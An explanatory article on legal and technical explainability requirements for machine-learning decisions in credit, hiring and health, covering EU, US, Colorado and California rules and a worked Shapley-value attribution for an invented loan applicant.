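# Explainability requirements for machine-learning decisions in high-stakes settings

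## What it means to explain a model's decision

Explainability requirements are legal or professional duties to give reasons for the results when machine-learning models are used in consequential decisions. They weigh most heavily in lending, hiring, medicine and public benefits, where a wrong output can cause someone to lose a home or be misdiagnosed. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to supply these reasons, have no agreed definition of "explainable". A rejected applicant, a doctor and a regulator may all ask for an explanation but need largely different information.

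### From features to a decision

A model works on features, which are pieces of information that it takes in or detects in its input, such as an applicant's income or a mark on an X-ray. To train a model, developers gather past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that were or were not repaid, and run a learning algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those outcomes. The developers choose the type of model, the algorithm and the data, but usually not the numbers. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, traces the black box problem to the fact that the people who build a model do not wholly determine how it does its task. For each new case, the trained model computes a score, and a person or a fixed rule turns the score into a decision. Either step can go wrong on its own. For example, a badly chosen cut-off produces bad refusals even when the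 scores are sound.

Take an invented lender that uses three features: yearly income in thousands, debt ratio in per cent, and the percentage of borrowers in the applicant's neighbourhood who default. Its model is this formula:

Score = 600 + 2 × (income − 30) − 3 × (debt ratio − 30) − 4 × (neighbourhood default rate − 5)

The lender subtracts another 12 points if the debt ratio exceeds 31% and the neighbourhood default rate exceeds 8%. The pass mark is 600. Ana earns 34 thousand, has a debt ratio of 32% and lives in a neighbourhood where 9% of borrowers default. Her score is 600 + 2(4) − 3(2) − 4(4) − 12 = 574, so the lender refuses her.

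Anyone can work through this formula by hand, so the model is readable and its own structure is the explanation. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) lists four mathematical properties that help keep a model readable. The first is having few variables. The second is linearity, as when each extra thousand of income adds two points, whatever the applicant earned before. The third is monotonicity, which means that moving a feature steadily in one direction never makes the score reverse direction. The fourth is continuity, which the lender's formula lacks, because in a neighbourhood with a default rate above 8%, an applicant loses 12 points at once when their debt ratio passes 31%.

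The fraud-scoring system described in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) is opaque, meaning that a person cannot follow its path from input to output by reading it. About 4.2 million times a day, it runs 87 features of a transaction through 250 decision trees and combines the results into one score. Each tree is a branching series of up to six yes-or-no questions, with up to 64 end points, so the whole model can have 16,000. A person could read any single question, but nobody could run the whole model in their head. Being able to do so is the minimum test of understanding that Selbst and Barocas adopt.

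Small tree-shaped models are often readable, but a tree shape doesn't guarantee readability. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) gives the example of a decision tree that has to separate the points above a diagonal line from those below it. The tree can do this only by breaking one simple rule into many if-then steps, which are about as informative to a human as the weights in a neural network.

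Even a simple model can be opaque if it is kept secret, as Ana's lender may do with its short formula. Zednik therefore treats opacity as a relation between a system and a person. He adapts a definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys developed for computer simulations, under which a system is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not know all the elements relevant to explaining what it does. On this account, the lender's formula is transparent to the analyst who maintains it and opaque to Ana, who has only a refusal letter. Publishing the internal numbers of a large model would not make it transparent to everybody, since most people would need to know different elements.

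### Four questions

An explanation can mean an account of how the model works in general. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) compares this to explaining how to bake a cake, where one gives the rules without referring to any particular cake. For the lender, this kind of explanation would consist of the formula and the pass mark.

A general account of the model may mislead someone who asks why Ana scored 574. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that a model can give income half the weight across all cases while credit history decides one particular case. An explanation of a single output usually ranks the main factors or gives each feature an attribution, which is a measure of how much that feature moved the output away from a chosen reference case. Researchers have built many methods for computing attributions,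 and even someone who can see the whole formula must choose one to divide Ana's shortfall among her three features.

An applicant who was refused a loan might ask what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation answers this by stating how the input would have had to differ, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. A program finds such an explanation by searching for a small change to the input that flips the output, which doesn't require examining the model's internals. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, stress that many such explanations are usually true of the same decision. Which change is smallest depends on how one measures the distance between two applicants, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

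Knowing what would have changed a model's output does not settle whether the decision was justified. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skill service jobs. A screening algorithm rejected him after a personality test. Suppose he would have got an interview with a better test result. This counterfactual fully answers what would have changed the output, but whether the rejection was wrongful still depends on whether he scored badly because of his illness and whether the illness mattered to the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs indicating that it had not affected his performance. Another applicant with the same test result and the same true counterfactual might have no such reports, and nothing inside the model would distinguish the two cases.

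Some counterfactuals come much closer to showing that a decision was wrong. If an applicant would have got the interview had she been white, with everything else the same, she hardly needs a further argument. But that conclusion also depends on a rule about which features an employer may use, and the rule comes from outside the model. Selbst and Barocas argue more generally that describing how a model operates cannot show why it is right to decide that way. People usually rely on intuition to judge whether the factors a model uses seem relevant, but intuition fails when the model finds a pattern that is reliable and strange. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to someone based on the fruit that person eats for breakfast. Even though that rule is easy to understand, nobody could say whether it would be fair to apply it to a loan.

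Writers disagree about how an explanation relates to a justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats the explanation as one part of the justification, which adds why the outcome is right and just. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) separates the two, since a justification says why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. Górski builds on that separation. He argues that since nobody asks a judge how their neurons fired, a bank should give customers the facts, the legal and contractual provisions and a chain of argument, and leave out the model's weights. He is right that weights are useless to most borrowers, but the comparison is too generous to lenders. A judge's written reasons have consequences because a higher court can test them. A letter that a bank composes after its model has refused someone commits the bank to very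 little unless it gives the reasons that actually determined the score.

### Who asks, and what for

Explanations take time to produce, and nobody demands one for every decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that people generally feel entitled to an explanation when the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect an error. For example, hospitals make newly graduated doctors explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but mostly stop asking as the risk of error falls.

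The affected person may want to correct the decision, contest it or get a different one next time. To correct it, Ana needs to see the figures that the lender held about her; Huang and Grote judge counterfactuals an inefficient way to find mistakes in the data. To get a better result in future, which the literature calls recourse, she needs advice she can act on, such as completing one more internship rather than being three years younger. Contesting a past decision requires nearly the opposite kind of information, because the features that a decision-maker may not use (race, sex, age) are mostly ones that nobody can change at will. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both purposes. Recourse also assumes that the decision was sound, whereas a person who contests it suspects an error, and the institution may have an interest in showing her only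 harmless counterfactuals. Huang and Grote argue that her evidence need only show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review.

An official or doctor who receives an output has to decide whether to follow it. In Zednik's example, a loan officer must know that a risk value of 0.794 is high before acting sensibly on it. In the fraud-scoring case, analysts who review flagged payments want to see which features triggered the flag, so they can override false alarms quickly and accurately. The official or doctor may then have to pass the reasons on in another form. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) observes that a clinician wants to inspect each feature's contribution, while the patient needs an accessible account that does not cause alarm.

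Auditors and regulators look for patterns across decisions, such as whether a loan model has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. They cannot determine this from a single applicant's letter. They also want records from which they can reconstruct any one decision later. A person who contests a decision has to find the error, but developers and the institutions that use a model have to show auditors and regulators that it is reliable.

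Developers need to know what happens between input and output so that they can find and repair faults. Zednik thinks most other stakeholders benefit more from knowing which facts about applicants and the world the model has learned.

Sheh and Monteath offer a way to specify such needs along three dimensions: source, depth and scope. Source is where the explanation comes from. An introspective explanation comes from the process that produced the decision and keeps that process's meaning. A post-hoc rationalisation is produced after the fact by a separate method that observes an opaque model. Some explanations fall in between, and even an introspective one can be worthless, such as a printout of every number in a neural network. Depth ranges from naming the features that mattered, through showing how the model used them, to tracing how the training data made the model behave that way. If an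 image classifier on a military machine mistakes a turtle for a weapon, highlighting a patch of shell helps, but the people in charge also need to know what in the training led to the error and where else it will recur. Scope is whether the explanation covers particular decisions or the model's behaviour more widely. Sheh and Monteath call the narrower scope "justification", but they don't mean that the decision was right.

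They apply the scheme to uses of AI. Extended to the four audiences, it comes out roughly as follows.

| Who asks | Purpose | Source | Depth | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Correct, contest or change the outcome | The decision process itself, above all when contesting | Which features, and how the model used them | This decision |
| Official or doctor | Follow the output or override it | The decision process, or a well-tested approximation | Which features, and how the model used them | This decision, and where the model tends to fail |
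| Auditor or regulator | Check legality and reliability | The decision process itself | Back to the training data | Single decisions and general behaviour |
| Developer | Find and repair faults | The decision process itself | Back to the training data | Mostly general behaviour |

### Faithful and plausible

Sheh and Monteath think an explanation constructed after the fact is enough when a service robot has surprised its owner, as long as it fits the behaviour the owner is likely to see. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they want the true reason. But the person who receives an explanation may be unable to tell which kind it is.

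*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computed, and plausible if it sounds right to a person. It can be either one without the other. A letter telling Ana that the lender refused her because of her short employment history would be plausible but unfaithful, because the formula doesn't use employment history. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that in this situation a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

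Asking people whether an explanation is good measures only its plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, but they learn nothing true about how the model reached its output.

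Faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so the two will diverge on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and range of cases. Researchers have no settled way to measure this. They cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, and their tests rest on different assumptions, so results vary from one task or model to the next. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the matter an open problem. A vendor who describes an explanation as faithful should therefore be able to name the test and the cases it covered.

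## What the law requires people to be told

Laws that require decision-makers to explain their decisions differ in what triggers the duty. The strongest rights under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) cover decisions that a computer makes without a person playing a real part. Under US credit law, the trigger is the refusal itself, so a borrower can get reasons whether a neural network or a branch manager made the decision. The EU's AI Act and new rules in Colorado and California apply when an organisation uses certain kinds of software in listed areas such as lending, hiring and housing.

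Small changes in procedure can therefore change what someone like Ana is told. If a loan officer considers her score of 574 before signing the refusal, the case may fall outside both the GDPR's rule on automated decisions and California's rules, but the lender's duty under US credit law stays the same.

### The GDPR and the right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain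 human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the organisation, which the regulation calls the controller, to tell people about automated decision-making when it obtains their data. Article 15(1)(h) lets a person ask later. The controller must then disclose that automated decision-making exists and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for that person. It has one month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex.

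In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling closed much of the large gap that the word "solely" seemed to leave in consumer credit, where one company often computes the score and another acts on it. A bank had refused someone a loan based on a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the outline of its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that only its customers took decisions. If the Court had accepted that argument, the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because the agency would not have been the decision-maker and the bank would not have known how the score was calculated.

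In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming trade secret protection.

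The agency lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" in her score, and the Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the agency had forecast her behaviour. The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, declined to act because it considered that the agency had already said enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the agency still had to tell her.

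The expert said CK should receive the data about her that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. To let her check this information, the agency should also supply a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court had reason to want such checks, because the information CK had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

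On the Vienna court's evidence, the agency's account of equal weights was plausible but unfaithful. The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. If the real assessment differed from the equal-weighting result, the agency has to explain the difference. This is the most important part of the ruling for anyone who writes explanations, because it makes it unlawful to explain a decision by describing a simpler calculation that wasn't the one used, however clear the description is.

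The Court then held, in paragraph 59, that a controller cannot comply by simply handing over a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The controller must still give an explanation when the process is complex. The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the controller used, and *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a non-binding press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, adds that they must also be able to understand how the controller used it. None of this bans formulas. The lender's three-feature formula is short, and sending it to Ana with her own figures worked through would probably satisfy the Court better than many summaries of more complicated models.

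In paragraph 62, the Court suggests a workable alternative for profiling like CK's. The national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Ana's lender could write that a yearly income of 47 thousand instead of 34 thousand would have brought her score to exactly 600. This is true, but she would not learn from it that her neighbourhood counted against her. The person must also be able to understand which data the controller used, so a lender that sends only a counterfactual risks not meeting this requirement, and it could easily add a list of the features. The Court also set no rule for choosing among the many counterfactuals that are true of one refusal.

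Trade secrets can limit what the person sees, but the controller can no longer decide this alone. If it believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person receives. An Austrian statute generally ruled out access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a member state cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

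The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to verify what the agency told her. The Court of Justice replied that she can check her own personal data under the general right of access, but it did not give her the other people's scores that the expert wanted her to have. If the agency objects to disclosing those scores, it must submit them to the authority or court. In practice, a judge or regulator may be able to test whether an explanation is faithful when the person who received it cannot.

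The ruling also settled a long-running dispute among legal scholars over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. Sceptics pointed out that Article 22 mentions human intervention and the right to contest a decision, but not explanation. Explanation appears only in recital 71 of the preamble, and recitals are not binding by themselves. Their opponents found the right in the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court agreed with the opponents, reasoning that people cannot usefully contest a decision until they understand the reasons for it. It described Article 15(1)(h) as giving people a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. The right applies only to decisions that are automated in the sense of Article 22.

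Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to recast it from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. A company could then treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal is part of a wider package of digital reforms. The part on AI became law in July 2026, but it amends the AI Act and does not change Article 22. The GDPR amendments are in a separate bill, and the rules described here apply until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

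### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a human takes the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, bases on output from certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

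Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the main elements of the decision, which is different from the logic of the model. If a benefits officer combines a risk score with an interview and a medical file, the explanation would have to cover what the score contributed and what else decided the matter. That is closer to what Górski thinks customers should receive. The article sets no deadline for the explanation. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so a person covered by the GDPR's rule will normally use that instead.

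Article 86 applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. These uses include recruitment, credit scoring, admission to education and eligibility for public benefits. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device under the product laws in Annex I, so Article 86 gives patients no right to an explanation when a radiologist relies on it. The listed use for credit scoring also excludes fraud detection.

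The rules for high-risk systems have been postponed. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main duties for high-risk systems, so one could argue that it took effect earlier. But the right covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the rules that define those systems are also postponed. An organisation can reasonably plan for December 2027, though a court might not dismiss a request made before then.

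### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has required reasons in consumer lending since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, lenders must give reasons for an "adverse action", such as refusing an application or closing an account. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. It can include its reasons in that notice or tell the applicant that she may request them within 60 days, and it then has 30 days to answer a request.

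The reasons a lender gives must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. Regulation B expressly bars a lender from saying only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or fell short of the qualifying score. A letter telling Ana only that she scored 574 and needed 600 would therefore be unlawful, even if the numbers were correct.

The official commentary on the regulation comes close to requiring faithfulness. The stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This holds even when the applicant cannot see what the factor has to do with credit; the commentary's example is the age of a car. So if the neighbourhood default rate was a principal reason for refusing Ana, the letter has to name it. The commentary prescribes no single method for identifying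 the principal reasons, and the choice of method can change which reasons the letter gives.

The American notice gives little detail in other respects. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how long would have been enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, disclose any credit score it used and the key factors that lowered the score, and tell the applicant about the right to a free copy of the report and to dispute mistakes. Business borrowers with revenue above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask.

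In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, published a circular stating that a lender using a complex algorithm must still give specific and accurate reasons, even if the algorithm makes them hard to identify. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on the regulation's sample form when it did not describe the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring.

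Lenders would be unwise to treat the withdrawal as relaxing their duties. The circulars interpreted duties that already existed and that remain in the statute, the regulation and its commentary, none of which makes an exception for opaque models. According to the material on sample forms in Regulation B, ticking the closest listed factor is not enough if the lender used a different one. Refused applicants can also sue under the statute without waiting for the CFPB. The withdrawal does leave lenders without a clear statement of how the agency would apply these rules to machine learning, and it gives applicants less assurance that the agency will apply them.

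A second change came in April 2026, when the CFPB issued a rule that removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. Under that doctrine, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that fell much more heavily on one protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. Deliberately treating applicants differently because of race or sex is still unlawful, and the duty to give reasons is unchanged. But an applicant whose letter lists her neighbourhood's default rate as a reason can no longer bring a disparate-impact claim under Regulation B, and would have to rely on other federal or state law.

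### Colorado

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law, which never took effect, with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and covers "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The definition doesn't require machine learning, so a scoring system that runs Ana's short formula would count. The law applies to decisions in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits.

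The duties begin when the output "materially influences" a decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. On 19 November 2026, the Colorado Department of Law adopted rules that explain this standard. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an output may qualify under the rules if the person responsible for the decision reviews it, if someone uses it to filter or narrow the information under consideration, or if it produces the decision without meaningful human involvement. In the law firm's example, an employer has software rank several hundred applicants, and a manager then mostly interviews those at the top. The ranking may trigger the law even though the manager makes every hiring decision.

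Before using the technology, the deployer must clearly notify people that it does so, and a prominent public posting is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the part the technology played in it. The deployer must also explain the person's rights and offer a simple way to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the personal data. A refusal counts as a decision against the person, and so do materially worse terms than similar people received, if those terms are likely to restrict access.

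The bill does not expressly require the deployer to tell the person the main reasons for the output. But its definition of "meaningful human review" requires the reviewer to have enough information, excluding trade secrets, to understand the principal factors behind the output. On the statute's wording, the employee who reconsiders the decision to refuse Ana therefore has a stronger claim to the reasons than Ana does. The legislature left the details of the notice, including standards for describing the technology's role, to the attorney general's rules.

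After an adverse outcome, the person can ask how to correct wrong data and can request human review. Ana could have a mistaken debt ratio corrected, but not the score itself, because the statute excludes opinions, predictions and scores. The deployer must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to the National Law Review (2026), the adopted rules direct companies to consider the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of a review, its technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. A company that declines a review must support its decision with specific evidence.

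Colorado gives trade secrets more protection than the EU does. The deployer may withhold them without first showing them to a court or regulator, but it must tell the person that it has withheld something. Lenders can use their federal adverse-action notice to meet Colorado's requirements too, but only if it contains everything Colorado requires. The federal notice doesn't usually mention software, so a lender would have to add at least the technology's role and instructions for exercising the state rights. The adopted rules also expressly include loan servicing and debt collection in financial services.

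The exemptions are wide, and some exclude people who have a lot at stake. The law does not cover fraud-prevention technologies, so a customer refused service because of a fraud score gets no notice under it. Hospitals and other organisations covered by federal health-privacy law mostly owe patients only a general notice that they use advanced technologies, though they must say more when software helps decide who qualifies for financial assistance. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Department of Law stated in October that the act does not apply to state and local governments, although the department encouraged them to comply voluntarily. This gap is serious because the law lists public benefits among the areas it covers, and government agencies decide many claims for those benefits.

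Only the attorney general can enforce the act. If a violation can still be fixed, the company normally gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general may act. This grace period ends in 2030, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). For the first year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

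Enforcement may also start late. The AI company xAI has challenged the act in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until about 17 December 2026, to ask the court to block the act. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. The duties still begin on 1 January, so a company that waits for the ruling before preparing its notices may be in breach from that date.

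### California

California's rules, issued under the state's consumer privacy act, take effect on the same day. They apply to fewer decisions but require businesses to disclose more. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover only businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, hold personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado has no size limit and includes nonprofits. The California act also exempts personal information covered by the federal financial-privacy law, which excludes much of consumer lending from the rules.

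California's rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026) lists three conditions for human involvement to keep a system outside the rules: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If a hiring manager meets all three, the employer's ranking software falls outside California's rules, though it may still be covered in Colorado. The employer would struggle to claim the exclusion if the manager simply works down the ranked list, because that does not serve California's purpose in having a reviewer.

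The requirements apply to decisions that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or contracting opportunities, compensation or health care. When or before a business collects a person's information, it must give a notice that describes which categories of information affect the output, what kind of output the system produces, what role a human plays and what happens to people who opt out. Later, anyone who asks can get a plain-language explanation of the system's purpose and logic. According to Zweifel-Keegan, this includes how the system processed that person's information, the parameters and the specific output, and how the business used the output to reach its decision.

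People can also opt out of automated decisions, unless the business lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. There are other exceptions, such as for tools that only assess whether someone can do a job or a course of study, if the tools work for this purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. A business that offers the opt-out needs a second way of making the decision, and setting that up may be harder than providing the explanation.

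### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Trigger | Recipient | Required content | Timing | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which another company draws strongly | The person whose data the controller used | Procedure and principles actually applied, which data counted, significance and consequences | General information when the controller obtains the data; reply to a request within one month, extendable by two | Trade secrets and third-party data, after an authority or court has weighed them |
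| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on output from a listed high-risk system, with significant effects that the person considers harmful | The affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, with no fixed deadline; high-risk rules apply from December 2027 | Critical infrastructure, most medical devices, cases that other EU law already covers |
| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Adverse action on credit, by any method | The applicant or borrower | Specific principal reasons | Usually 30 days after a completed application; reasons may follow on request | Lighter duties towards larger business borrowers |
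| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Output that materially influences a decision in a listed area | Consumers, including employees and job applicants | Prior notice; after an adverse outcome, the decision, the technology's role and the person's rights | Before use, and within 30 days after the decision | Trade secrets, fraud prevention, most health providers, many insurers, government bodies |
| California: privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human in a significant decision | California consumers, including job applicants | Prior notice; on request, purpose, logic, output and how the business used it | When collecting the data or earlier, and on request | Smaller businesses, data under federal financial-privacy law, some hiring and admissions tools |

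Most of these laws concern the affected person, but some information goes to the other audiences. Colorado requires developers to tell deployers about a system's intended and harmful uses, the categories of training data and the known limitations. A bank that buys its scoring software could hardly explain the software's part in a refusal without this information. Colorado also requires both developers and deployers to keep records for at least three years. Data protection authorities in the EU can demand all the information they need to do their work, which is far more than CK could obtain for herself.

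An organisation that has to satisfy several of these laws should start from a record of what the model did with the person's data. It can then shorten that record into a list of reasons for American law or a counterfactual for European law, and add the name of the software for Colorado. Writing the letter first is riskier. The credit agency in CK's case had a simple sentence about equal weights, but more than five years after losing in the Austrian court it still owed her an explanation of the assessment behind the refusal.

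## How to state the reasons for one decision

The record of Ana's refusal contains three figures about her and a score of 574. A lender can derive reasons from this record by computing attributions or counterfactual explanations. Computing both for Ana shows how much of an explanation comes from the model and how much from the writer's choices.

### Shapley values

According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), credit-scoring research on attribution methods mostly covers SHAP and LIME. SHAP uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. It treats the features as the players and divides the difference between two scores among them.

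To explain Ana's score, we can start with the average applicant, who has an income of 30 thousand, a debt ratio of 30%, a neighbourhood default rate of 5% and a score of 600. We then change the first three figures to Ana's one at a time and note how far the score moves at each step. Raising the income to 34 thousand always adds 8 points. Raising the debt ratio to 32% lowers the score by 6 points if the neighbourhood rate is still 5%, but by 18 points if it is already Ana's 9%, because the lender deducts an extra 12 points only when both figures are high.

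The result therefore depends on the order of the switches, and nothing in the model justifies choosing one order over another. Shapley's solution is to average over all the possible orders, of which there are six for three features. In three of them, the debt ratio changes before the neighbourhood rate and lowers the score by 6 points. In the other three, it changes afterwards and lowers the score by 18, so its average effect is −12. The neighbourhood rate lowers the score by 16 points if it changes before the debt ratio and by 28 if it changes after, so its average effect is −22. Together with +8 for income, the attributions add up to −26, the gap between 574 and 600.

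For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature k is:

φ(k) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include k, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the score of a hybrid applicant who has Ana's values for the features in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before k, and the second is the change in score from adding k to S. For Ana's debt ratio, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for income alone, 1/6 for neighbourhood alone and 1/3 for both, so φ = 1/3(−6) + 1/6(−6) + 1/6(−18) + 1/3(−18) = −12.

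The version that fills in missing features from a single reference case is called Baseline Shapley. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to refused loans at Wells Fargo. SHAP, as defined in 2017, instead averages the model's output over the values the missing features could take, which is harder to compute.

The exact Baseline Shapley calculation needs one run of the model for every possible hybrid, which is 8 runs for Ana but more than 10²⁶ for the 87 features of the fraud-scoring system described earlier. Kernel SHAP avoids this by sampling, and Tree SHAP by using the structure of decision trees. Analysts can also group related features and switch each group as a whole. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) divides a credit record into six groups,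 which reduces the number of runs to 64 for each reference. It keeps a card's balance, limit and utilisation together because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, and changing just one of the three would create a record that nobody could have. But an attribution to the whole group doesn't show which of the three to name in a letter.

### Choosing the reference case

An attribution explains why Ana scored lower than a particular reference, so a different reference can produce different reasons. Suppose the lender compares her with an applicant who barely passed and had an income of 36 thousand, a debt ratio of 26%, a neighbourhood rate of 10% and a score of 604. The gap between their scores is now 30 points.

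| Feature | Average applicant: own effect | Share of penalty | Attribution | Applicant who just passed: own effect | Share of penalty | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +8 | 0 | +8 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Debt ratio | −6 | −6 | −12 | −18 | −12 | −30 |
| Neighbourhood rate | −16 | −6 | −22 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Total | −14 | −12 | −26 | −18 | −12 | −30 |

The average applicant's figures are both too low for the penalty. Both have to change before the 12 points are lost, so each feature is assigned half the loss. The applicant who just passed already lives in a neighbourhood with a rate above 8%, so changing the debt ratio triggers the penalty whatever order the features are changed in, and the debt ratio is assigned the whole loss. The neighbourhood rate was the main reason in the first comparison, but in this one it counts in Ana's favour and would drop out of the letter.

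Both calculations are correct. The average applicant scores 600, which is also a pass, so the two references are only 4 points apart. The reasons differ because the two people reached similar scores in different ways, one with average figures throughout and the other with low debt in a riskier area.

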